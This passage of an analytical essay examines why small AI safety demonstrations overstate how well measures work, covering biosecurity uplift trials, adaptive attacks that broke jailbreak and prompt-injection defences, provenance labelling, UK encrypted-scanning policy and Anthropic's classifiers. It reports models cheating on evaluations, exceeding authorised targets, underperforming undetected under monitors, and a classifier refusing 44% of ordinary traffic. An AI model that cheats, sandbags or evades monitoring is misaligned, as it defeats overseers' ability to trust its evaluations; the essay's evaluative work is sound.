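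Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference is far too small to show that the models made people worse. The models seemed to help with some parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

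Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined data from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to models would multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect may therefore be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. They had planned the trial on the assumption that models would raise completion of the central tasks from 18.8% to 40.4%, a factor of about 2.1. The trial neither confirmed nor ruled out an effect of that size. At the completion rates observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

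The trial still gives regulators a reason not to treat benchmark scores as estimates of how much a model helps novices. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials for the cloning task. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

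Other features of the trial make it hard to say how much a real attacker would benefit. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked some answers, which would tend to make them more useful. But participants had only four hours of training with them, and a determined attacker could practise for longer. The laboratory also supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one complete project. All the models dated from mid-2025, so the trial can't show how much a current model would help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

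### Ruling a risk in and ruling it out

Defenders of evaluation can accept these problems and still argue that testing is worth requiring, because a test can be good evidence of a danger even if it is poor evidence of its absence. If testers watch a model break into a well-protected computer, they know that it can. If the model fails, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or too little computing power, or the model may have performed below its ability.

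Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The test detects the capability in 60% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 2% of models that don't. A positive result raises the regulator's estimate from 20% to 88%, but a negative result lowers it only to about 9%. For a negative result to lower the estimate to 1%, the test would need a detection rate of about 96%. Testers rarely know their test's detection rate, so a regulator can judge a negative result only if the testers state what they assumed about it.

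The argument depends on false alarms being rare. If the test wrongly indicated danger 20% of the time, a positive result would raise the estimated probability of danger only to 43%. Memorised answers can cause false alarms, as can cheating that testers count as success. A benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a recorded demonstration that somebody has checked. Bad behaviour in a test also needs checking, in case the model behaved badly only because it recognised a simulation.

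METR's test of Sol is a good example of evidence that a behavior occurs. It showed that Sol sometimes cheats, although it could not establish how long a task Sol could complete. METR cautions that its instructions and the wording of its tasks may have influenced how often Sol cheated, so the rate may be different in ordinary use.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In 2025, developers added safeguards when their tests could not rule out that models would help with biological weapons. That was a reasonable response to this uncertainty. The wet-lab trial doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, since the interval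 around its estimated effect includes a substantial benefit to novices.

A perfect result can be particularly hard to interpret. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond an authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra did so in none. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. However, OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules.

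METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it was easy to see and OpenAI had detected and reported it. A later model that misbehaved much less might be better aligned, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that traditional pre-release testing isn't enough to tell which, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

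## Why do small demonstrations overstate how well a measure will work?

A small experiment can leave readers too optimistic about a safety measure even when researchers report every number correctly. A short test run by one team, with nobody trying hard to defeat the measure, tends to make it look more effective than it is. This applies to watermarks, unlearning, detectors and evaluations, so a policymaker can look for these conditions without knowing much about the technique.

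### Nobody has tried hard to defeat the measure

Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them, has the longest record of what happens when someone tries to break a defence. Much of the early work concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, but so slightly that a person sees no important difference. For example, an attacker might change a few pixels in a picture of a cat so that software labels it guacamole.

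Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods proposed by other researchers for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. One detector caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When they designed their attack to evade the detector as well, every attempt succeeded, and the alterations only had to be about 10% larger. They also defeated the other nine methods.

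*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in something the model reads, such as an email).

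| Year | Defences tested | Defences defeated | How the original authors had tested them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 10 | Often with weak attacks or very simple images |
| 2018 | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly | Mostly with standard attacks, about a third with adaptive ones |
| 2020 | 13 | 13 | Nearly all with adaptive attacks, but incomplete ones |
| 2025 | 12 | 12, most with a success rate above 90% | With fixed lists of known attacks, or generic automated attacks |

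Across the four studies, 42 of 44 defences failed at least partly. The two that held up in 2018 both used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. The better one classified 47% of attacked images correctly, consistent with the original claim. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests. However, the method reduces accuracy on ordinary images, works poorly for large models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

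The way the defences were first tested explains much of this record. In 2018 the standard attacks followed a classifier's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless, so these attacks failed. Altered images that caused errors still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by estimating the gradient in other ways.

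By 2020 researchers had largely accepted that they should test their defences with adaptive attacks, but all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined still fell short of what their developers claimed. The developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack would have beaten all thirteen, so a fixed set of attacks can't replace a person who studies the particular defence.

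Researchers working on language models then mostly went back to fixed tests. Attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded only about 1% of the time against two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In a competition they ran, over 500 participants together found a successful attack in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded only 69% of the time on a subset of those scenarios. They list unlearning among the fields with the same history, and retests of unlearned models show the same pattern.

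### Small samples hide rare failures

Suppose a team sends 20 dangerous requests to a chatbot and it refuses them all. If the chatbot really fails with probability p, the chance of 20 refusals in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Statisticians often report the failure rate at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time. For n trials without a failure, this 95% upper bound is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

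With 20 trials it is 14%, so a chatbot that answers one dangerous request in seven could plausibly have passed the test.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate compatible with the result | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | about 780,000 |
| 20 | 14% | about 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

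The first row is not far-fetched. When Li and colleagues ran an automated attack on their unlearned model, they used two questions.

These are upper bounds, so the chatbot may be much safer. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble the requests the chatbot will get in use and that they are independent, and twenty rewordings of the same question are closer to one independent trial than to twenty.

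Even the bound from 3,000 trials gives little assurance against someone who searches for failures, because it applies to the average over randomly chosen requests. Suppose the chatbot fails on all dangerous requests in one rare language and no others, and 0.1% of dangerous requests are in that language. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, but a user who translates her requests into that language will succeed every time.

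The attacker doesn't need to know about the weakness in advance. If she makes 1,000 random attempts a day, she has a 63% chance of finding a failure on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. She can then reuse the method and post it online. If she can tell from the chatbot's replies when she is getting close, she will probably find a failure sooner. Running more random trials would lower the statistical bound on the failure rate, but it wouldn't measure how hard the remaining failures are to find.

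### Several organisations have to act

Some measures work only if several organisations each do their part, but a demonstration may involve only one of them. Signed metadata is one such measure. When a generator makes a picture, its software records which tool made the picture and when, calculates a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs the record and fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Editing software can add its own signed entries.

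The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and its records are called Content Credentials. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses that Content Credentials describe a file's history and do not prove that its content is true. For example, a correctly signed photograph can still show a staged event.

The signature reveals changes to the record but can't stop anyone from deleting it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of how people respond to AI labels, notes that a screenshot removes the metadata and that platforms which don't support the standard may strip it. A missing record therefore doesn't show that a picture is genuine.

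A viewer sees a label only if the generator attaches the record, the file keeps it until upload, and the platform reads it and displays a label. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested the whole process by publishing 516 posts of AI content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube and checking which were labelled. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. In a similar test by the Washington Post, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, all eight platforms removed the record from an AI video. Only one warned viewers, in the video's description.

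Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

The labels failed at different points. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its own website, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The device used for uploading also mattered. An Adobe executive who works on the standard told Indicator during its first audit that many platforms read the records but sometimes keep the information for internal use. But the technology can work when every organisation does its part. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit.

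Some invented numbers show how quickly the losses add up. Suppose 100 AI pictures go through four steps, and each success rate applies to the pictures that got through the step before:

| Step | Success rate | Pictures remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The generator attaches the record | 90% | 90 |
| The record survives until upload | 80% | 72 |
| The platform reads it | 50% | 36 |
| The platform shows a label | 60% | 22 |

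The generator would succeed 90% of the time in a laboratory test, but viewers would see a label on only 22% of the pictures. Making the generator perfect would raise this to only 24%, while making every platform read the records would raise it to 43%. For viewers to see a label on 90% of the pictures, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 97% of the time. A deceptive user can also take a screenshot, which makes the second step fail for that picture.

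Indicator's audits took place before the European marking duty began in August 2026, so labelling may have improved since. However, incompatible records were still a problem in September. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law, examined files before uploading them to four platforms. Files from Grok, Gemini, Adobe and OpenAI contained C2PA data, but an image from Meta had only a different metadata label, which a platform that looked only for C2PA data would miss.

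C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labelled over 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own labels. This is evidence of very wide use, but readers can't calculate a success rate from it because the announcement doesn't give the number of AI-generated items that TikTok failed to label.

Platforms have also begun to rely more on creators to label AI content. In December 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Instagram was giving creators more responsibility for labelling. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Facebook was changing its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content. These changes may help with creators who forget or don't bother to add a label, but platforms still need their own way to recognise AI content because people who want to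 deceive viewers won't label it voluntarily.

### Costs and wrongful refusals appear at volume

A research team can ignore costs that an operator cannot. For example, MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the model twice and compares the actions it takes. Doubling the computing for a few hundred test tasks costs very little, but a company that spends $100 million a year running its model might have to spend nearly twice as much to use MELON.

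Delays also add up. A safety check that takes a fifth of a second is barely noticeable in a single reply, but it adds ten seconds to a task in which an AI agent has to wait for the check at each of 50 steps.

Wrongful refusals are particularly easy to miss in a small test. Suppose a filter blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. A team that tries 200 harmless requests has a 37% chance of seeing no wrongful refusals. A service that receives 10 million harmless requests a day would block 50,000 of them. If one in a hundred of the affected users complains and each complaint takes five minutes, staff will spend about 42 hours a day answering them. When dangerous requests are rare, most of the filter's refusals may also be mistakes, because even 0.5% of the harmless requests can outnumber all the dangerous ones.

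Many safety experiments measure only how many attacks a defence stops. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that a model can get a perfect score on such a test by refusing every request. Testers therefore also need to measure how useful the model remains, which is difficult because people use language models for so many purposes.

An operator can't always fix missed attacks by making the filter stricter. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful prompt injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many more harmless messages.

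People also have to correct a deployed detector's mistakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' rules, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when the platform wrongly labels their work as AI-generated. A laboratory test of a detector doesn't need an appeals process, so the detector's reported cost doesn't include one.

### The model and the attackers change after the test

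A test result applies to one version of a system, but companies often change their models without announcing it. Rando and colleagues warn that researchers then can't confirm whether a result still holds, or even which version they are testing.

A safety measure can become less effective when the model it protects changes, even if the measure itself stays the same. Suppose a filter misses dangerous requests in a rare language, but the model behind it doesn't understand that language. Testing would reveal no harmful answers. If the company later installs a model that understands the language, the gap in the filter becomes dangerous.

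Attackers also learn to get around a measure. Around the time of GPT-3.5, developers tried to protect their systems by adding short instructions to the model's prompt. Nasr and colleagues recount that attackers quickly learned to write instructions that cancelled them. A list of known attacks also goes out of date, because developers can train a model to refuse everything on the list while attackers move on to something else.

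Changes can also improve a measure. In Indicator's second audit, every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of AI content than it had five months earlier. Newer language models are also generally harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept this for average attacks but argue that developers have made little progress on the worst case. A determined attacker can still get a dangerous answer from most models, even though an ordinary user may be less likely to get one by accident.

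### Successful results are easier to publish

Researchers usually find it easier to publish a measure that works than one that doesn't. Suppose 100 teams each develop a different safety measure, every measure fails 14% of the time, and each team runs 20 trials. About five teams will see no failures by luck. If only those five publish, a policymaker who reads every paper will find five perfect records for measures that each fail 14% of the time.

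A single team can produce the same effect by trying many versions of a measure and reporting only the best. That version will usually do worse on new cases, even if nobody was dishonest.

The topics researchers study also affect what policymakers can learn. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research increasingly focused on pre-deployment work, such as training models to behave well and testing them. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers addressed high-stakes deployment issues, including misinformation, medical and financial uses, and hallucinations.

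Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have little commercial incentive to publicise problems with their products, and that outside researchers can't get the usage data they would need to study those problems. So the companies, which have the best evidence about how a measure works in practice, may have little reason to publish it.

The count relied on a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, and it left out smaller companies and universities elsewhere. It counted published papers by topic, so the 4% and 6% figures don't measure how often failed experiments go unpublished. The figures do suggest that a literature search will find much more about measures in the laboratory than in use.

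### Attack papers can be selective too

A researcher who proposes a defence might object that attacks deserve the same suspicion. A paper that breaks a well-known defence attracts attention, while a failed attack may never be published. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attack papers typically described only the attack that worked. If many attackers tried and failed to break other defences, the finding that 42 of 44 defences failed would exaggerate how weak defences are in general.

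This is a good reason not to treat 42 out of 44 as an estimate for all defences, though the researchers took some care over selection. Carlini and Wagner used the first seven papers that had proposed detectors. Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at the conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access, except those with mathematical guarantees, and reported the two they couldn't defeat. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences before they knew the results and published every result. Before submitting the paper, they contacted the people who had developed the defences, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

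Selection also matters less when testing a claim that a particular defence is robust, because one successful attack within its threat model refutes the claim, even if many other attacks failed.

Scoring can also exaggerate an attack's success. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack worked, and Rando and colleagues note that these judges may count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks weren't exploiting scoring errors.

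The objection that attackers were given unrealistic access is harder to dismiss. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that most research had assumed an attacker with full access to the model, and examines whether defences that fail in that setting might still stop somebody with less access. *Ares* (2022) reports that companies knew about adversarial attacks but found the subject "futuristic". Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. A 95% success rate under those conditions doesn't mean that 95% of ordinary users who tried would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

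Attackers who know less about a defence have still done well in some tests. Six of the ten detectors in the 2017 study were much weaker than their authors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know they were there. Nasr and colleagues beat MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% with full knowledge. In this case, secrecy helped a little but didn't make the defence reliable.

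Full access is realistic for anyone who downloads a model. People who can only send requests to a company's model may still be able to practise on a similar one, since an altered image that fools one classifier often fools another. Carlini and Wagner used this to attack detectors whose internal settings they didn't know. They trained their own copies and developed the attacks on those.

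## How does a research result become a claim of feasibility?

Researchers usually state the limits of a result somewhere in their paper. Officials, journalists and campaigners then repeat the result in fewer words, and can drop a limit each time. The WMDP conference abstract, for example, said only that unlearning "may" offer a way to reduce misuse, while the launch post said that the method removes hazardous knowledge. In a British dispute over encrypted messages, however, ministers were confident before the experiment had begun.

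### The Safety Tech Challenge Fund

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so WhatsApp and Signal can't check the messages they carry for images of child sexual abuse. One proposed solution is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone examines a picture before it is encrypted. Some of this software compares the picture with a database of known abuse images, and some uses an AI classifier to recognise new ones. The main steps of the dispute over client-side scanning are on the public record, and the detectors it concerned have the same kinds of weakness as detectors of AI-generated pictures.

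In September 2021 the UK government launched the Safety Tech Challenge Fund to pay for prototypes. It announced that the winning companies would "show the silicon valley giants" how to continue detecting abuse images. The fund was therefore meant more to prove that this was possible than to find out whether it was.

Five projects won £85,000 each that November, with another £130,000 available for the strongest. They still had five months of development and evaluation ahead when the UK government's *Government funds new tech in the fight against online child abuse* quoted the Digital Minister, Chris Philp, as saying it was "entirely possible" for platforms to use end-to-end encryption without hampering efforts against child abuse.

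The fund's organisers were more careful when they answered suppliers' questions in February 2022. They said in the Safety Tech Network's *Safety Tech Challenge Fund* that the tools were "at the proof of concept phase" and were intended to be feasible. The UK government also called them proof-of-concept tools on a showcase page, but added that they "demonstrate the art of the possible".

In July 2022 ministers proposed an amendment to the Online Safety Bill, and the Home Office defended it in a factsheet, *Amendment to the Online Safety Bill* (2022). The factsheet said "Our view is that it is possible" to combine this kind of encryption with children's safety. Its next sentence cited the fund as supporting tools that "could" detect abuse. The passage still presented feasibility as an opinion, but it no longer called the tools proofs of concept.

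A year later, the Home Secretary presented this opinion as a finding, writing in The Telegraph that the fund had "demonstrated" that detecting child sexual abuse on encrypted services was "technically feasible", according to the University of Bristol, which quoted the article to dispute it.

The government had asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, to evaluate the five prototypes independently. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* lists criteria that include performance, security, fairness and the effect on human rights. But *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023), an article on the computer security blog Bentham's Gaze, reports that the evaluators said they had been unable to assess the tools' effectiveness, robustness, performance or scalability. The article's author is a harsh critic of the fund and had sat on the panel that awarded REPHRAIN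 its grant. He accepts that nobody could expect a proof of concept to have all these properties. Still, these properties make up most of the difference between a proof of concept and a deployable measure, and the Home Secretary's sentence mentioned none of them.

The sentence is defensible if "technically feasible" means only that somebody can do it once. Software can inspect a picture before a phone encrypts it, and the evaluators found that none of the tools was designed to break the encryption itself. But they objected that users' messages would no longer be confidential if software inspected everything before encryption, and that the tools had no built-in safeguard against their use to search for other content. Awais Rashid, REPHRAIN's director, called the technology "not fit as a solution" but did not say that detection was impossible.

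The claim also combined two tasks of different difficulty. In April 2023, the European Parliament's research service concluded in a draft assessment that tools for finding known abuse images were accurate, but tools for finding new images or adults grooming children were substantially less accurate (EPRS, 2023). The British fund had paid for both kinds of tool. Cyan Forensics matched pictures against known material, while T3K-Forensics and DragonflAI tried to recognise new images. A member of Parliament who read that detection was feasible could not have told which task the minister meant. Claudia Peersman, who led the REPHRAIN evaluation, also said that no existing tool could detect victims of every ethnicity, age and gender, because the training data was not diverse enough.

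### The certainty trough

Ministers, who had sponsored the research, expressed more confidence in it than the academics who examined the prototypes. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. People who produce the evidence about a technology have doubts because they know how many judgements went into it. People who are close to the technology but do not produce the evidence tend to be the most certain. Those furthest away, including its opponents, are also doubtful. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the evidence.

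MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, called it an oversimplification to expect confidence in a technology to rise with knowledge of it, and cited several studies that suggested a more complicated pattern. Lahsen (2005) criticised this idea after observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. Modellers were sometimes less able than users to identify their models' shortcomings. Producers and users were also hard to tell apart, because scientists at several sites had helped to build the models.

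The British case only partly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough. Philp was certain and the evaluators were not, as MacKenzie would expect. But Hanah Mercer, the head of DragonflAI, was certain too. In the November 2021 announcement, before the five months of funded work, she said, "We have proven the technology is viable". MacKenzie would have expected her to be uncertain because she was a producer of the evidence, though she was also selling a product.

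Research on attacks gives another reason not to rely on producers' doubts. The developers in the studies described earlier knew their own defences better than anyone, but outsiders broke nearly all of them. This fits Lahsen's finding better than MacKenzie's diagram.

None of this tests the certainty trough in AI policy. Testing it would mean asking developers, officials, lobbyists and outside researchers how sure they are that a measure will reach a stated performance, and then measuring the performance. MacKenzie studied missiles and Lahsen studied climate models, so for now the trough is a useful analogy. It suggests that officials should ask the people who ran an experiment how sure they are, and also ask someone who has tried to break the measure.

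### What 76 experts meant by "feasible"

Policymakers who have no trial to consult may turn to expert opinion. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of the largest AI models could take, and reported that at least 91% of the experts thought each measure technically feasible. They published the results as *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* in November 2024, when the European Union was preparing guidance for those developers.

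The 303 people invited to take the survey specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A quarter completed it, and another 29 started but did not finish. About 80% of the respondents worked at universities or non-profit organisations. Roughly 52 of the people invited worked in industry, but only six of the respondents did, so the survey includes few views from the people who would have to build and run the measures.

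The survey asked how far respondents agreed that a measure would reduce each of four risks, such as disruption to critical services. They could choose one of five levels of agreement, "I don't know" or "Not feasible". The last option was for those who believed scientific or technical understanding was too immature for developers to implement the measure robustly. Uuk and colleagues counted everyone who had not chosen "Not feasible" as thinking the measure feasible, although the survey did not ask this directly.

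About 8% of respondents chose "Not feasible" for unlearning, so the survey's method counts the other 92% as in favour. But that 92% includes the 25% to 30% of respondents, depending on the risk, who chose "I don't know". About 65% of respondents rated how effective unlearning would be.

Even the 65% may not have believed that unlearning was ready. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. They could therefore rate the benefit of a reliable unlearning method without believing that one exists. Only 24 respondents commented on feasibility. Those who discussed unlearning called it too new and not robust enough, and worried that people could recover the capabilities it was supposed to remove.

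The wording also became stronger between the question and the recommendations:

| Where in the paper | Wording | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Survey form | "Not feasible" is one of seven possible answers | A respondent may raise an objection |
| Results | At least 91% are "assuming" that each measure is sufficiently feasible | At least 91% did not raise that objection |
| Summary of findings | At least 91% "thought all of the measures were technically feasible" | The same |
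| Policy implications | Experts think many feasible measures "could be implemented and legally mandated" | Nobody asked whether the measures were ready to become law |

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They list the assumption of good execution as a limitation, including in their summary, and warn that it may have made their feasibility assessment too optimistic. A policymaker who hears only the 91% figure will not know about that warning.

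The figure is more believable for some measures than for others. Protecting whistleblowers needs no scientific advance, so it is unsurprising that 99% of respondents were counted as thinking it feasible. The survey is least informative about measures such as unlearning, where the science is the main obstacle.

It provides no support for a claim that watermarking is feasible, because watermarking was not among the 27 measures. In a preliminary survey, 15 people rated a longer list for effectiveness, and techniques for identifying AI-generated content ranked among the bottom five. One participant commented that bad actors could turn to open-source alternatives.

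Expert opinion is still useful for choosing which measures to test and finding out what might go wrong, but it can't supply a false positive rate, a running cost or the time an attacker needs. Informed expectations can also be wrong. The biology trial described earlier was planned on the expectation that language models would more than double the share of novices who completed the central tasks, but the group with models did no better than the group without.

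### Were policymakers misled?

British ministers had access to the evaluators' doubts, but they had commissioned the experiment to support a position they already held. The scientists at REPHRAIN published their criteria and results and urged Parliament to study them. Leading cyber security experts also criticised the bill in an open letter.

The government also amended the bill to require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to commission a report from a "skilled person" before ordering a company to scan encrypted messages, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Government boosts protection for encryption in Online Safety Bill*. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would not use the power until scanning was "technically feasible", according to Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk*. The evaluation may have contributed to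 these changes, but so may warnings from several messaging companies that they would have to leave the country.

Other official documents have stated the limits clearly. EPRS told the European Parliament which kinds of detection were less accurate. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, which governments commissioned, warns them about the limits of testing before release. Politicians can repeat such qualifications too. In a foreword to the report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that risk management frameworks worldwide "are still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

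The claim that policymakers are routinely misled rests on memorable cases like these, which can't show how often officials overstate a demonstration. To measure that, researchers could take a random sample of published proofs of concept, list the limits stated in each, find every official document that cites them, and record which limits those documents repeat. The sample would have to include demonstrations that officials described accurately, which are easy to miss because they rarely start a public argument.

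### Reasons to overstate and to understate

People can exaggerate or play down a result without being dishonest, because their work gives them reasons to notice some facts more than others. In the British case, the companies that won funding had a chance of more money if their prototypes looked strong, and the government planned to assess whether they could sell their tools. A law that required scanning would have created customers for them. Messaging companies had reason to oppose such a law, because they would have had to install the tools and answer to their users. They may sincerely care about privacy, but avoiding the requirement would also save them money.

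Academics depend on grants, and funders sometimes reward large promises. Bentham's Gaze recounts that the call for proposals that led to REPHRAIN strongly encouraged applicants to promise the impossible for political reasons, and that the winning team declined. Academics can also gain from calling a technology immature, because the usual remedy is more research. Peersman proposed an international standard for testing these tools, with shared benchmark data. This is a sensible response to the problems her team found, and it would also create work for centres like hers.

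Ministers had been told that encryption and child protection were incompatible, and a prototype gave them a convenient answer. The answer was fair as long as they claimed only that a method existed. Later they had a reason to be cautious, because promising to wait for feasible technology let them pass the bill without settling the argument over encryption.

Advocates look for evidence that helps their cause. Three of the six people who wrote the expert survey worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had published a position paper on the AI Act. That affiliation may help explain why the survey moves from the ratings to what regulators should mandate, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

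Opponents of a measure also have an incentive to treat each weakness as proof that it can never work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had opposed the British bill from the start, described the minister's September statement as a sheepish acknowledgement that the government might be unable to use parts of the law. That reading is plausible, but in the passage EFF quoted, the minister promised to wait until the technology was feasible, which leaves open whether it will be.

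The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) recommended REPHRAIN's framework for assessing scanning tools and concluded that client-side scanning should be rejected as "incompatible with a safe overall finding of technical feasibility". The word "safe" makes this a judgement about privacy and security as well as engineering. The Internet Society also described the framework as "comprehensively tested" on the British prototypes, although the evaluators had been unable to assess four basic properties of those tools. If the evaluation could not establish how well the prototypes detected abuse, it does not support the Home Secretary's claim that they had proved themselves, or a claim that they would fail to detect abuse. The evaluators' objections to scanning private messages would apply even to a perfect detector.

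## Which AI safety measures have moved from demonstration to use?

The British scanning tools were still proofs of concept when ministers began to cite them. Classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous requests are already in use. Anthropic described a prototype in January 2025, put a later version into a product that May and has since rebuilt the system. Nearly all the performance figures are Anthropic's own, even those from attacks by outsiders, because the company chose the questions and graded the answers.

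The classifiers are separate AI models that run alongside the chatbot on the company's computers. In the first design, one reads the user's request and another reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, and either can block the exchange. The developers start with a list of allowed and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to generate many sample conversations in different languages and styles, and the developers train the classifiers on these conversations.

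### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to try to break the prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The researchers gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer the vast majority of dangerous questions in a subject.

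The attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One had seemed to, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let text through briefly after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues took this as a reason to test the installed system as well as the classifiers.

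Attackers had partial successes. Over 30 reports contained at least half the detail for the easiest question, and nine met that standard on more than six questions. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, since a method that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because they were mainly worried about novices, who would need reliable help with many consecutive steps. The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all of them is 22% for a three-step project but 0.6% for a ten-step one. Sharma and colleagues offer this kind of model only as an illustration, and it is less reassuring about people who already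 know most of the steps or can find the missing ones elsewhere.

The experiment showed that a classifier could withstand months of paid attacks, but no chat service could have accepted the prototype's drawbacks. The main one was that it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It also needed a lot of computing power.

### The revised version of January 2025

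Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that blocked only questions about chemical weapons. They measured three things on it:

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Computing cost | baseline | 23.7% higher |

This stage added evidence about cost and ordinary users, which the prototype's test had lacked. Refusals rose by 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would have been refused more often than the average suggests.

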